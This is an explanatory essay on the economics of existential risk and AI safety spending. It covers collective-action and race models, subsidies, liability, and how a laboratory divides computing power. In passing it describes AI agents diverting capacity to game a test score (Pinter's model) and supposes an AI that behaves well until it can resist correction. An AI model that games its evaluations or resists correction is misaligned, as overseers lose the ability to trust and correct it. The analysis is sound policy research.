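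Carl Shulman objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats policy on existential risk as one collective choice between consumption and danger, which he calls "assuming away approximately all of the problem". A commenter reproduces his criticism under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019), the forum post where Aschenbrenner released his draft. He argues that a world that made such choices collectively would have no nuclear weapons, and after SARS it would have prepared well enough to stop Covid-19. In practice, even the largest country contains a small fraction of humanity, politicians care mostly about their own terms of office, and each voter bears a tiny part of any loss. Even rich countries may also build dangerous technology because they fear conquest by a rival.

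In the example, merging ten groups into one raises the weight on survival tenfold. Cutting the discount rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent raises it by about the same amount if the hazard stays at 0.1 percent permanently. Patience matters far more only if the hazard eventually falls enough for humanity to have a very long future. In that case, a country that stopped discounting the future might value safety thousands of times as much, while a country of average influence that cared equally about everyone abroad might value it ten times as much.

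Shulman and Thornley also argue that if governments applied ordinary cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes, existential risk would fall by almost as much as under a policy that gave enormous weight to future generations. If they are right, most of the missing safety work has little to do with impatience. In their calculation for the United States, the benefit to Americans alone exceeded the cost, which implies that some of the shortfall also has little to do with countries ignoring benefits to foreigners. A country that neglects projects that pass this test does less than even the selfish groups in the formula would.

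Aschenbrenner's hope about institutions is more reasonable for dangers that last for centuries than for AI, where governments may have only a few decades to learn to coordinate.

Like the planner, uncoordinated groups move workers into safety as they get richer if $\gamma$ is above 1, but they do so later and at a much higher level of danger. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's state-risk model, the planner starts giving up consumption when $b\,\delta V$ reaches 1, while each of ten groups waits until it reaches 10. With the numbers from their simulation, the groups start around 2130, when the hazard is nearly 0.9 percent a year, compared with 2049 and 0.18 percent for the planner. The chance of long-run survival drops from 65 percent under the planner to about 10 percent.

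In the comments on Leopold Aschenbrenner's post, Philip Trammell, who supervised the 2019 draft, suggested comparing the value of faster growth with the value of moving from separate national choices to the global optimum. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, asked in the same comments whether extra safety spending might now do much more good than extra growth. Aschenbrenner replied that it might, but that the effect of safety spending could be temporary, whereas a year of slightly faster growth makes people permanently richer and more willing to pay for safety.

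In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, coordination raises the chance of survival far more than a jump in technology does. Skipping ten years ahead in technology adds about 0.7 percentage points to the planner's chance of survival, while merging ten groups into one adds about 55 points. According to the abstract of their 2024 paper, faster growth typically raises risk only if it is directly dangerous or if policy fails badly enough. In this model, division into ten groups makes long-run survival unlikely, but it is not a severe enough policy failure for faster growth to raise risk.

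### Safety that customers pay for

Firms pay for some AI safety without regulation because unsafe products cost them money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. For example, the firms might be travel agencies whose chatbot could give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the cost of such accidents, so a safer model is worth more to them.

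The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the access fee, adds safety training of its own and competes for customers. More safety training data lowers accident costs, with diminishing returns. The provider's data helps every firm, but less effectively than a firm's own data, which fits its particular business.

Competition makes the firms spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, so part of its gain comes at their expense. Suppose there are five firms, their products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and accident costs halve whenever safety data doubles. If the firms do the last of the training themselves, Tsoy's formulas imply that they use about 53 percent more safety data than would maximise joint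 profit. That amount is about 3 percent less than would maximise "market welfare", which adds the customers' gains from trade but doesn't directly count the harm that accidents do to them.

The provider is more likely to spend too little, because its training benefits every firm but it receives only part of that value through bargaining. The firms would sometimes be willing to pay jointly for more safety, but they don't, because each negotiates its own fee. This is a smaller version of the public-good problem in the ten-group example.

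Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk, and the model's reasoning doesn't extend to it. A travel agency pays for a chatbot that gives better legal advice because the agency itself avoids complaints. If it paid extra for an AI system less likely to kill everyone, its rivals would be equally protected and have lower costs. Customers may still pay for some protection against catastrophe by accident, since a method that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably could also make a dangerous system easier to control. The extent of this overlap is unknown, but it is probably smallest for dangers that never appear in ordinary use.

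### Prices as a check on AI agents

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, studies whether prices can restrain AI systems even when nobody pays for safety. In the model, a firm gives computing capacity to an AI agent (a system that completes tasks on its own). The agent values the firm's profit, but also a score that its owner doesn't care about, such as one earned by passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The agent uses some of the capacity to raise this score, and the owner can't directly prevent this.

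Falling wages discourage agents from diverting further from useful work. When agents everywhere do less useful work, firms want fewer workers, and wages fall. This makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, so each agent gives up more profit if it diverts further.

Pinter then assumes that diversion raises the chance of a common loss, which destroys part of the whole economy's output. Harm can cross between firms, as in the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A common loss reduces profits but leaves the agents' scores unchanged. As a common loss becomes more likely, useful work becomes less attractive to the agents, so they divert more capacity, which makes the loss more likely still.

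In one numerical example, where the loss destroys 99 percent of output, this feedback produces three possible outcomes with the same technology. Agents divert about 3, 35 or 87 percent of capacity, and the chance of the loss is about 14, 83 or 99 percent respectively. When agents divert little, expected profits stay high, which gives them a reason to keep diverting little. Heavy diversion removes that reason, so market discipline is weakest when the loss is most likely.

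Pinter asked leading AI models to estimate realistic values. Their central estimates imply a single outcome with fairly little diversion. This is weak evidence, because nobody has measured these quantities and the reliability of such models is itself in question.

Investors make the situation worse because each takes the common risk as given when deciding how much AI capacity to install, just as a small group in the earlier formula nearly ignores its own effect on the hazard. In the one-industry version, Pinter finds conditions under which a small coordinated cut in capacity would make people better off.

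Firms can also pay to verify what their agents do, a form of safety work. If every firm verifies more and keeps the same AI capacity, agents do more useful work, but wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which removes part of the benefit. People may not be better off after paying for the verification. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can raise welfare without reducing useful production. This is similar to the planner's choice to move workers from production into safety.

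### The subsidy that closes the gap

A subsidy can make each group choose the planner's split. Suppose that a common fund pays a fraction $z$ of the consumption that a group gives up when it moves workers into safety. The group's condition becomes

$$\frac{1-z}{l}=\frac{\delta V}{N}\left(\frac{\beta}{1-l}+\frac{\epsilon}{l}\right).$$

The planner's condition is

$$\frac{1}{l}=\delta V\left(\frac{\beta}{1-l}+\frac{\epsilon}{l}\right),$$

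so the two match when

$$z=1-\frac1N.$$

With ten groups, the subsidy is 90 percent. Each group then pays a tenth of the cost of its safety work and receives a tenth of the benefit. In the example, the subsidies total about 5.6 percent of world consumption. If every group contributes equally to the fund, each gets back what it paid in.

A subsidy alone is enough here only because workers have just two possible jobs. In reality people can also work fewer hours or switch to safer ways of making the same goods, and a tax on dangerous production encourages both. The right tax equals the harm that extra production does to outsiders, which is

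$$\epsilon\,\delta V\left(1-\frac1N\right)$$

as a share of the value produced. This is 6.9 percent in the example. Combined with a 90 percent subsidy for the wages of safety workers, it gives the planner's split again. The tax raises 6.9 percent of consumption and the subsidy costs 5.1 percent, so the tax pays for the subsidy with some left over. This is true whenever $\epsilon$ is larger than $\beta$. The tax rate should use the hazard of 0.1 percent that the world would have under the policy, rather than the 0.175 percent that it has without one. The subsidy rate doesn't depend on the hazard.

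Countries have no common treasury to run such a fund, but a matching agreement could work the same way. If every group promises to hire one more safety worker whenever another group does, a group that hires one worker gets ten. Hiring that worker is then worth as much to the group as it would be to the planner. The groups would need a way to check that the new workers really work on safety, and they would still be tempted to cheat.

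A national government can use taxes to subsidise safety research, but each firm counts so little of the benefit that the right subsidy is close to 100 percent. At that rate, a firm gains by labelling ordinary engineering as safety research. This would be hard to police in AI, where the same research often improves both safety and capability. It may be simpler for the government to employ the researchers directly or to require specific precautions.

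Tsoy compares several policies for ordinary accidents. A minimum standard raises safety spending only if it is above what firms already do, and a very strict one makes firms stop using the model or drives the provider out of business. Fines raise safety spending but reduce profits. Subsidies raise both, but taxpayers have to fund them. If firms already add their own safety training, subsidising it raises total safety, while a subsidy for the provider can make up for the payments that firms fail to arrange among themselves. Tsoy counts slower adoption as a disadvantage of strict rules, but if a system might kill everyone, slower adoption could be a benefit because each extra user might add to the danger.

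A tax on AI capacity can also backfire if it falls on the wrong industry. Pinter gives an example with two industries, software and consumer devices, whose products people use together. More AI in the device industry makes devices plentiful and software relatively scarce. Software prices rise, so agents in software firms find useful work more rewarding and divert less, and total diversion falls. In this example, taxing AI capacity in the software industry therefore raises welfare, but taxing it in the device industry lowers welfare. The effect disappears if people can easily substitute one product for the other. The example is a reason to tax dangerous behaviour rather than AI in general, where regulators can tell the two apart.

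### Why liability fails for extinction

When a firm harms outsiders, courts usually make it pay. A firm that expects to pay for all the damage it does has the same incentive as a single actor who bears the whole loss, and the government doesn't need to calculate a tax in advance. This works reasonably well for harms such as a chatbot's bad legal advice.

Liability works less well as disasters get larger, because a firm can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a firm worth \$1 trillion causes an accident that kills a million people. If each life is valued at \$10 million, the damage is \$10 trillion. The firm goes bankrupt after paying a tenth of that, so its owners have about as much reason to prevent the accident as one of ten equal groups has to prevent a global catastrophe.

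A firm would never pay damages for causing human extinction, however strict liability law is, because no victims, courts or firms would remain. Compulsory insurance doesn't help, since the insurer would never have to pay a claim for extinction and competition would push the price of that cover towards zero. The firm's owners and staff have some reason to be careful because they would die too, but that reason doesn't depend on liability law.

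The payment therefore has to come before the disaster. At \$10 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth \$3,300 trillion, so a firm whose system adds a one in a million chance of extinction each year should pay \$3.3 billion a year for the danger to Americans alone. But the charge is hard to set because a regulator has to choose the probability. A regulator who believed the risk was one in 100,000 would charge \$33 billion, and experts disagree about AI risk by much more than a factor of ten.

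Courts could avoid some of this guesswork by charging extra for accidents that people survive. If an accident had a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone, the firm would owe an additional \$33 billion. Firms would then have a reason to prevent the small accidents, and doing so would also prevent the large one. The approach fails if the fatal accident comes without smaller ones first, as it might if an AI system behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist correction.

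## How competition among AI developers changes the split

In the ten-group example, each group did too little safety work because most of the benefit went to outsiders. Competition gives AI developers another reason to do too little, because spending resources on safety makes a developer less likely to be first.

Suppose two firms are racing to build AGI, and only the winner gets a prize. Each firm has an even chance of winning, and each would build a system with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. A firm therefore has a 45 percent chance of winning and surviving. If it moved some researchers from capability to safety, its system's risk would fall to 9 percent, but its chance of winning would fall from 50 to 45 percent. Its chance of winning and surviving would drop to 41 percent, so it leaves the researchers where they are.

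The firm would lose the whole prize if its own system failed, so it isn't free-riding. If both firms moved researchers, they would still be equally likely to win, and each would have a 45.5 percent chance of enjoying the prize.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 model is the starting point for most work on this problem. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes and extends it. Each team starts with some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. Enmity, $E$, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

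The outcome is easy to work out for two teams that know each other's capability. Suppose that the leader is ahead by $\Delta$ and chooses safety level $q$. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below $q-\Delta$, which makes winning worth $q-\Delta$. Letting the leader win is worth $q(1-E)$. The follower gives up if

$$q(1-E)\ge q-\Delta,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q\le\frac{\Delta}{E}.$$

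With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 40 percent and still win. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity raises this limit to 80 percent. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can win with full safety. A planner would always choose full safety in this model, because nobody gains from getting AGI sooner.

### Why more firms take more risk

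In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides a fixed amount of resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives.

A simplified version of such a race shows why. Let $l$ now be the share of resources that goes to speed, and let $T$ be the industry's total resources, measured by how likely AGI would be to arrive each year if everything went to speed. AGI causes a catastrophe with probability $p$, which rises with $l$. The winner gets a prize $W$ if there is no catastrophe, and a catastrophe costs every firm $D$. With $N$ identical firms, the race is worth

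$$U=\frac{lT}{\rho+lT}\left[\frac{(1-p)W}{N}-pD\right]$$

to each of them. The fraction in front accounts for the wait, and the bracket is the value to one firm of AGI arriving, whoever builds it.

A firm that finishes first with a rushed system gives up $U$, the value of letting the race continue. Adding firms lowers $U$, because each firm's chance of winning the prize shrinks while its loss from a catastrophe stays the same. Each firm then gives up less by rushing, so it rushes more.

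In the next table, $D$ equals $W$, $\rho$ is 5 percent, $T$ is 20 percent, and $p$ is half of $l$. Each firm then does best where $1-2l=U/W$.

| Number of firms | Share spent on speed | Risk when AGI arrives | Value of AGI's arrival to each firm, as a share of the prize | Risk if every firm had twice the resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 15.5% | 69% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 45% | 22.4% | 16% | 21.6% |
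| 3 | 50% | 25.0% | 0% | 25.0% |
| 6 | 55% | 27.7% | −16% | 28.4% |
| 10 | 58% | 28.8% | −22% | 29.7% |

With more than three firms, each would prefer that nobody ever built AGI, yet they all keep racing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find such a threshold in the number of firms. Dziuda explains in a Harris School of Public Policy account of the research (2026) that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why some AI executives warn about the danger and ask for regulation while investing billions in going faster.

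Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they make it safer only when the number of firms is below the same critical size. With few firms, AGI's earlier arrival makes the race more valuable, so each firm has more to lose by rushing, whereas with many firms it brings a bad outcome closer, so each has less to lose.

If a planner ran the three firms in their joint interest, only 18 percent of resources would go to speed, and the risk would be 9 percent instead of 25 percent. Each firm's expected payoff would then be 9 percent of the prize, compared with zero in the race. A planner for the whole of society would also consider people outside the firms, who would benefit from AGI but would also die in a catastrophe.

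### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the desire to win from free-riding. In the model, three laboratories each choose what share of their computing power goes to capability research, while safety research gets a fixed 5 percent. The race starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the baseline, half of all computing power goes to capability research, the race takes 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Gan takes the last two figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats 75 percent as the top of a plausible range.

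One more month of delay costs a laboratory $\rho$ because the payoff comes later. It also costs

$$\frac{(N-1)\,\chi\pi}{N}$$

in lost chances of winning. Here $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the laboratories have at stake, and $\chi$ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds. With $\rho$ at 0.25 percent a month, $\chi$ at 0.075 and $\pi$ at one half, the total cost is 2.75 percent of the laboratory's expected payoff.

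If only one of $N$ laboratories slows down, the industry's cumulative risk falls by only $1/N$ as much as if they all did. A laboratory therefore accepts the delay only if a month's delay by everyone would lower cumulative risk by at least

$$N\rho+(N-1)\,\chi\pi,$$

which is about 0.083. This consists of 0.0025 for discounting, 0.005 for the danger that each laboratory creates for the others, and 0.075 for the contest. A common rule for all three would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0025, since nobody loses ground when everybody waits.

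| What drives the laboratories | Computing power for capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and free-riding | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Free-riding only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The race ends within six years even at a research share of 0.06 percent because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months.

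How much the contest contributes to the gap between racing and the common rule depends on whether the contest or free-riding is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap, and removing it second closes 39 percent, for an average of 65 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the average falls to 44 percent, and free-riding contributes more than the contest.

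Gan chose the strength of the contest, $\chi$, rather than measuring it, so that the laboratories would want the assumed 50 percent research share. The contest therefore accounts for whatever discounting and free-riding can't explain. Laboratories that believed the danger was much smaller might work just as fast without a contest, so the result doesn't show that real laboratories are knowingly trading safety for a prize.

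### Whether danger slows a race

Two recent models differ on whether a large enough danger would make all firms slow down if a catastrophe would ruin every one of them.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can each change how fast they advance their capability at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction $w$ of full speed, whatever the firms do. A disaster ends both firms' profits, and is possible only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge. Firms "pace" when they advance exactly as fast as safety knowledge, and so run no risk.

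Suppose that full-speed progress makes a firm's own profit grow at a rate $k_1$ and reduces its rival's growth by $k_2$. If both firms race instead of pacing, each one's profit grows faster by $(1-w)(k_1-k_2)$. When the hazard is lower than this, racing together pays better than pacing together, so pacing can't last. A firm whose rival will race regardless gains more from racing, $(1-w)k_1$, because only its own speed is in question. With $k_1$ at 50 percent a year, $k_2$ at 30 percent and $w$ at one half, the possibilities are:

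- below a hazard of 10 percent a year, the firms race;
- between 10 and 25 percent, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other, although both would be better off pacing;
- above 25 percent, pacing can last but unconditional racing can't.

These hazards are very large, and the firms would race at any lower hazard. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, and note that firms would pace more readily if they also cared about harm to society.

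Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive, because firms give up less speed by waiting for it. In the example, if safety knowledge advanced at 80 percent of full speed, firms could sustain pacing at a hazard of 4 percent.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about danger. Two players are ready to deploy AGI, and each decides whether to go first. Deploying costs $K$. With probability $1-p$ the system is safe and worth $W$, of which the follower gets a share $y$. Otherwise both players lose $D$. The payoffs are

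$$\text{leader: }(1-y)(1-p)W-pD-K,\qquad\text{follower: }y(1-p)W-pD.$$

The loss $pD$ appears in both, so it cancels when a player compares them. Each player wants to go first whenever $W$ exceeds

$$\frac{K}{(1-2y)(1-p)},$$

however terrible the catastrophe would be.

Suppose that $K$ is \$1 trillion, $D$ is \$10 trillion, $p$ is 20 percent and the follower gets nothing. The players deploy if AGI is worth more than \$1.25 trillion. Deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only above \$3.75 trillion, and for the two players together only above \$6.25 trillion. Tan calls the range between \$1.25 trillion and \$3.75 trillion the "suicide region" because players deploy even though they expect a net loss. A larger $D$ widens this range.

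Players who think they are more careful than their rivals deploy even sooner. If each believes its own system has a 20 percent chance of causing disaster and the other's has a 25 percent chance, the threshold drops from \$1.25 trillion to about \$0.6 trillion. In this case, a larger $D$ makes players deploy sooner, because each thinks disaster is less likely if it deploys before its rival.

The two models disagree because they assume different responses when one player holds back. In Tan's model, the rival immediately deploys an equally dangerous system, so holding back does not prevent the harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival may hold back too, and if it does, the danger disappears. Tan's result describes the last moments of a race better than the years before them, when a firm still has time to respond to its rival.

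Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in a model for the research organisation RAND, study the choice of whether to race. According to Tan, they find that mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Their report nevertheless suggests that current incentives favour acceleration. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in a country's interest, arguing that people may overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If racing does have that effect on opponents, acting on Tan's assumption that the rival will go ahead anyway could help make it true.

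### When a race reaches the planner's choice

*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a draft thesis by Currie (2026), adds the contest from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman to Jones's model of whether to run a dangerous AI. It keeps Jones's figures of 10 percent growth and 1 percent yearly risk. The team that runs the AI more wins, after counting any initial lead, and the loser gets a fraction $1-E$ of the winner's consumption.

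A follower who is $\Delta$ years behind has to add another $\Delta$ years of danger to win. The leader therefore runs the AI just long enough to make this unattractive. The race gives the planner's result if

$$\frac{g}{\delta}\ge\frac{-\ln(1-E)}{1-e^{-\delta\Delta}},$$

where $g$ is the growth from AI. When $E$ and $\delta\Delta$ are small, this means that the lead has to be at least $E/g$ years. If the loser gets 70 percent of the winner's consumption, the approximation gives 3 years and the exact formula gives 3.6.

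With half that lead and $\gamma$ at 1, the leader runs the AI for 139 years instead of the planner's 40, and the chance of survival drops from 67 to 25 percent. The race eventually ends because people become so rich that 30 percent more consumption is no longer worth the extra danger. Currie's formula gives a much shorter race if utility is more curved. With $\gamma$ at 2, the leader stops after about 13 years, compared with 4.5 for the planner, and the chance of survival is 88 percent instead of 96 percent.

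A team that trusts the winner to treat it well has little reason to overtake, so trust can substitute for a lead. Currie points out that by 1980 Japan's GDP per person was about 77 percent of America's, despite its defeat in 1945. This example may be too reassuring for AI, because the prospect of becoming richer may not make the loser more willing to accept defeat if the winner gains lasting power over it.

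### Policies for rival developers

In Gan's baseline, going from three laboratories to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent, while going to four raises it to 81 percent. A merger removes a rival and makes the merged firm bear more of the danger it creates. These calculations leave out the usual harms of monopoly, such as higher prices, and the political power a single AGI developer might have.

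**Resource limits.** The effect of limiting computing power depends on how safety responds to scale. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let firms buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. More performance wins the race but makes a system harder to keep safe. In the notation of the growth models, the odds of avoiding disaster are proportional to

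$$X_s^{\beta}X_p^{-\epsilon},$$

where $X_s$ and $X_p$ are the computing power used for safety and for performance. For identical firms, Jensen and colleagues find that dearer computing power makes disaster less likely only if the scale effect, $\epsilon-\beta$, is positive.

In the simplified race above, safety depends only on the shares of resources, so the number of firms matters but scale has no direct effect. Halving the resources of two well-funded firms would raise the risk slightly, from 21.6 to 22.4 percent. It would also delay AGI from about 6 years away to 11, giving safety researchers outside the firms more time to work. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest limiting the number of firms and supporting those that remain.

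Firms may respond to better safety by developing AI faster. In Gan's model, if a regulator raised the share of computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 percent, laboratories would raise the share spent on capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75 to 54 percent, but under a common rule on speed, the same safety share would reduce it to 4 percent. The model probably exaggerates the laboratories' response, because they would have no computing power left for customers and the model doesn't penalise them for this.

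The effect of a subsidy also depends on which firm receives it. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one firm can make disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because that firm can win comfortably and still spend heavily on safety. When performance makes safety much harder, a subsidy usually does more good if it goes to the more productive firm, since subsidising the other makes the race closer. Subsidising a firm often makes disaster more likely even if that firm takes safety somewhat more seriously than its rival.

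A firm that credibly promises to go slower can persuade its rivals to slow down too, but perhaps not by much. If one of the two firms in the simplified race commits to spending 42 percent on speed instead of 44.7 percent, its rival reduces its own share only to 44.2 percent. Both firms gain, but the rival gains about six times as much, so each would prefer the other to commit first. Committing to 30 percent would leave the firm worse off than not committing. In Gan's model, one laboratory that nearly stops capability research achieves only 27 percent of the risk reduction from a rule that binds all three laboratories.

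This is Gan's main criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The companies promise internal controls and outside audits, but the accord sets no limit on the speed of development and no penalties. Audits might make the systems safer, but each laboratory would still gain as much from moving faster.

Firms can pace each other only if they notice cheating in time. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a new model stays hidden inside the firm until its release. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead that its rival can't erase. In the earlier example, with firms discounting at 25 percent a year, pacing survives a detection delay of up to 2.4 years if the hazard is 15 percent a year, but only about 11 months if the hazard is 12 percent. Outside evaluators who track internal models could shorten the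 delay, and the firms might welcome them.

Tan thinks verification helps early in a race but could backfire near the end, when a firm that sees its rival about to win may rush to release an unsafe system.

**Sharing the prize or the research.** Tan proposes to address the final rush with a windfall clause, an agreement to share very large profits. In the \$1 trillion example, the follower would need to receive 40 percent of the prize for the two players to wait as long as a planner acting for both would. Sharing research findings could work even better in theory. In Gan's model, laboratories that publish every capability finding immediately slow to the coordinated pace, because none can get ahead. In practice, they would publish late, keep some findings secret and help foreign rivals.

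Tan would also make developers post a deposit before deployment and forfeit it if they deployed a system without independent safety certification. Tan sets the deposit at $2D$, or \$20 trillion in the example, and concedes that no player could pay this. But that formula applies to a penalty paid only if the system turns out to be unsafe. Under Tan's proposal, the developer always forfeits the deposit for deploying without certification, so $2pD$, or \$4 trillion, is enough. Even this amount counts only the two players' losses.

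### What the race models leave out

Most of these models leave out consumption, which is half of the planner's original problem. In Gan's model, laboratories use 45 percent of their computing power to serve customers, but the benefit to those customers isn't counted. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can develop AI at no direct cost. Such models can help explain how a developer divides its resources between speed and safety, but they can't be used to work out how many people should leave other industries to work on safety.

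Except for Currie's, these models also leave out the fact that richer people tend to value survival more. Their firms value every extra dollar equally, so larger profits never make them cautious. The omission matters little for a race that lasts 18 months. Even at 10 percent growth, the relative value of a life-year would rise only from 4 to about 4.5 in that time if $\gamma$ is 1.5. Over 30 years it would rise to about 25, and leaving out the change could greatly overstate how long people would tolerate the race.

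## When computing power is divided instead of labour

If AI systems can do research, a laboratory can run more copies of its models instead of hiring more researchers. Chips then become the scarce input, and the laboratory has to divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers, which takes the place of consumption.

Some laboratories already use AI for part of the work of building new AI models. Anthropic says its AI model, Claude, leads 26 percent of its AI research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from general instructions while people only supervise (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), this figure is for August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, and Claude did none of the measured work fully on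 its own. The figure calls for some caution because Claude also graded the tasks. IFP, an American think tank, describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies said that full automation of this research was close.

### A three-way split

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan studies one laboratory during the same 18-month transition as in the race model. The full-speed split of computing power is also the same, with 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers.

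The speed of capability research grows with the square root of its computing power. Halving its share of the laboratory's computing power slows the research by 29 percent at any given moment and delays the end of the transition by about four months. The delay would be 7.5 months if the laboratory weren't constantly adding chips.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, $S$, which multiplies the hazard rate by $e^{-S}$, so knowledge gained this month lowers the hazard in every later month. At the 5 percent safety share, each month of research lowers all later hazards by 8.3 percent. Half of this learning comes from watching models in use and needs no extra computing power. The other half rises with the square root of the safety share. Doubling the share to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only 21 percent, and raising it to 25 percent does so by 62 percent.

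A regulator wants to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible within two limits. No level of capability can be delayed by more than 12 months, because a rival could catch up. Customers also cannot lose more than a set share of the services they would have received during the transition. In the main case this cap is 11.5 percent, or about two months' worth. If all of the extra computing power for safety comes from customers at a constant rate, safety's share of computing power can rise from 5 to 14.8 percent, while the customers' share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent.

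### Who should give up the computing power

If the regulator starts from that split and shifts one more percentage point from customers to safety, customers lose services worth about as much as seven average days of service.

Taking a point of computing power from capability research delays the end of the transition by about three days. Safety researchers then have longer to work before each new level of capability arrives, but everyone also spends longer at each dangerous level. In the baseline, the benefit of the extra research time is larger, so taking a point from capability research lowers cumulative risk by 25 percent more than taking it from customers. Capability research is the better source as long as customers lose less than about 8.6 days of services as a result.

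That loss depends on what customers receive after the transition. If the laboratory can immediately give them all the chips that capability research no longer needs, their share of computing power jumps to 95 percent, and delaying such a large increase makes them lose nearly 12 days of services. If those chips are unsuitable for serving customers, the customers' share stays at 45 percent and they lose about 6.5 days. Taking computing power for safety from customers is as good as taking it from capability research when customers end up with 63.5 percent, which Gan calls the funding threshold. The next percentage point for safety should come from customers if their final share is above this threshold and from capability research if it is below.

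The threshold is sensitive to how quickly extra services lose value. Gan values services by their square root, which corresponds to a $\gamma$ of 0.5, far below the 1.5 that is common in the growth models. The threshold falls to 43 percent with $\gamma$ at 0.25 and rises to 240 percent with $\gamma$ at 0.75. Customers can't receive more than 100 percent of the computing power, so a threshold above that means that taking computing power from capability research always sacrifices less than taking it from customers. Gan cites short-run estimates in which a 1 percent price cut raises demand for AI services by slightly more than 1 percent, which implies a $\gamma$ just below 1.

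The best source of computing power also depends on the starting split. If capability research has more than 64 percent of the computing power, slowing it causes so little delay that it should be the source, however much computing power customers can use later. Gan infers from Anthropic's financial statements that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. Some of that served free users, so the share for capability research could still be below 64 percent. On balance, the evidence favours taking the computing power from capability research, despite the baseline result with full redeployment.

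A larger safety effort also strengthens the case for taking computing power from capability research, because each further percentage point that customers lose hurts them more than the last. Once the cap on lost services exceeds about 30 percent, taking computing power from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers could use every freed chip.

### What the extra safety work achieves

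The next table compares two plans that reduce customers' services by the same 11.5 percent without delaying anything. One keeps 14.8 percent of computing power in safety throughout. The other starts with more than a third in safety and cuts that to 5 percent by the time capability is halfway to its final level.

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Constant safety share | Most safety work early |
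|---|---|---|
| 75% | 58% | 51% |
| 25% | 16% | 14% |
| 10% | 6% | 5% |
| 5% | 3% | 3% |

If the laboratory may also slow capability research, the best plan Gan finds improves on the 51 percent by less than one percentage point. With a bigger sacrifice, capped at 69 percent of services, the best plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 21 percent, or to 14.5 percent if freed chips can't serve customers.

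All of these numbers come from a scenario built on people's judgements of probability. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives its 18 months and 75 percent only "for the sake of example". It also includes a guess that a strict limit on risk could reduce the 75 percent to about 40 percent. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, then works out how productive safety research would have to be to achieve it. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative risk of 1.39. Twelve months of safety research at the fitted productivity reduce it to 0.49, and the pause itself adds 0.02, for a total of 0.51, or a 40 percent chance.

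The benefit of safety work in the table therefore comes largely from the assumed benefit of the pause. The better plan in the table leaves a 51 percent risk of catastrophe. That figure would be 58 percent if the pause lowered the chance of catastrophe only to 50 percent, and 43 percent if the pause lowered it to 30 percent.

### Early here, late in the growth models

In the growth models, the best safety share rises as people get richer. In Gan's model, the laboratory should do more safety work relative to customer services at the start. To see why, let $R$ be the cumulative risk still to come. As long as no limit on the shares gets in the way, the best ratio of safety computing power to customer computing power grows each month at the rate

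$$2\rho+2g_P-g_K-g_Q-\frac{2\delta}{R},$$

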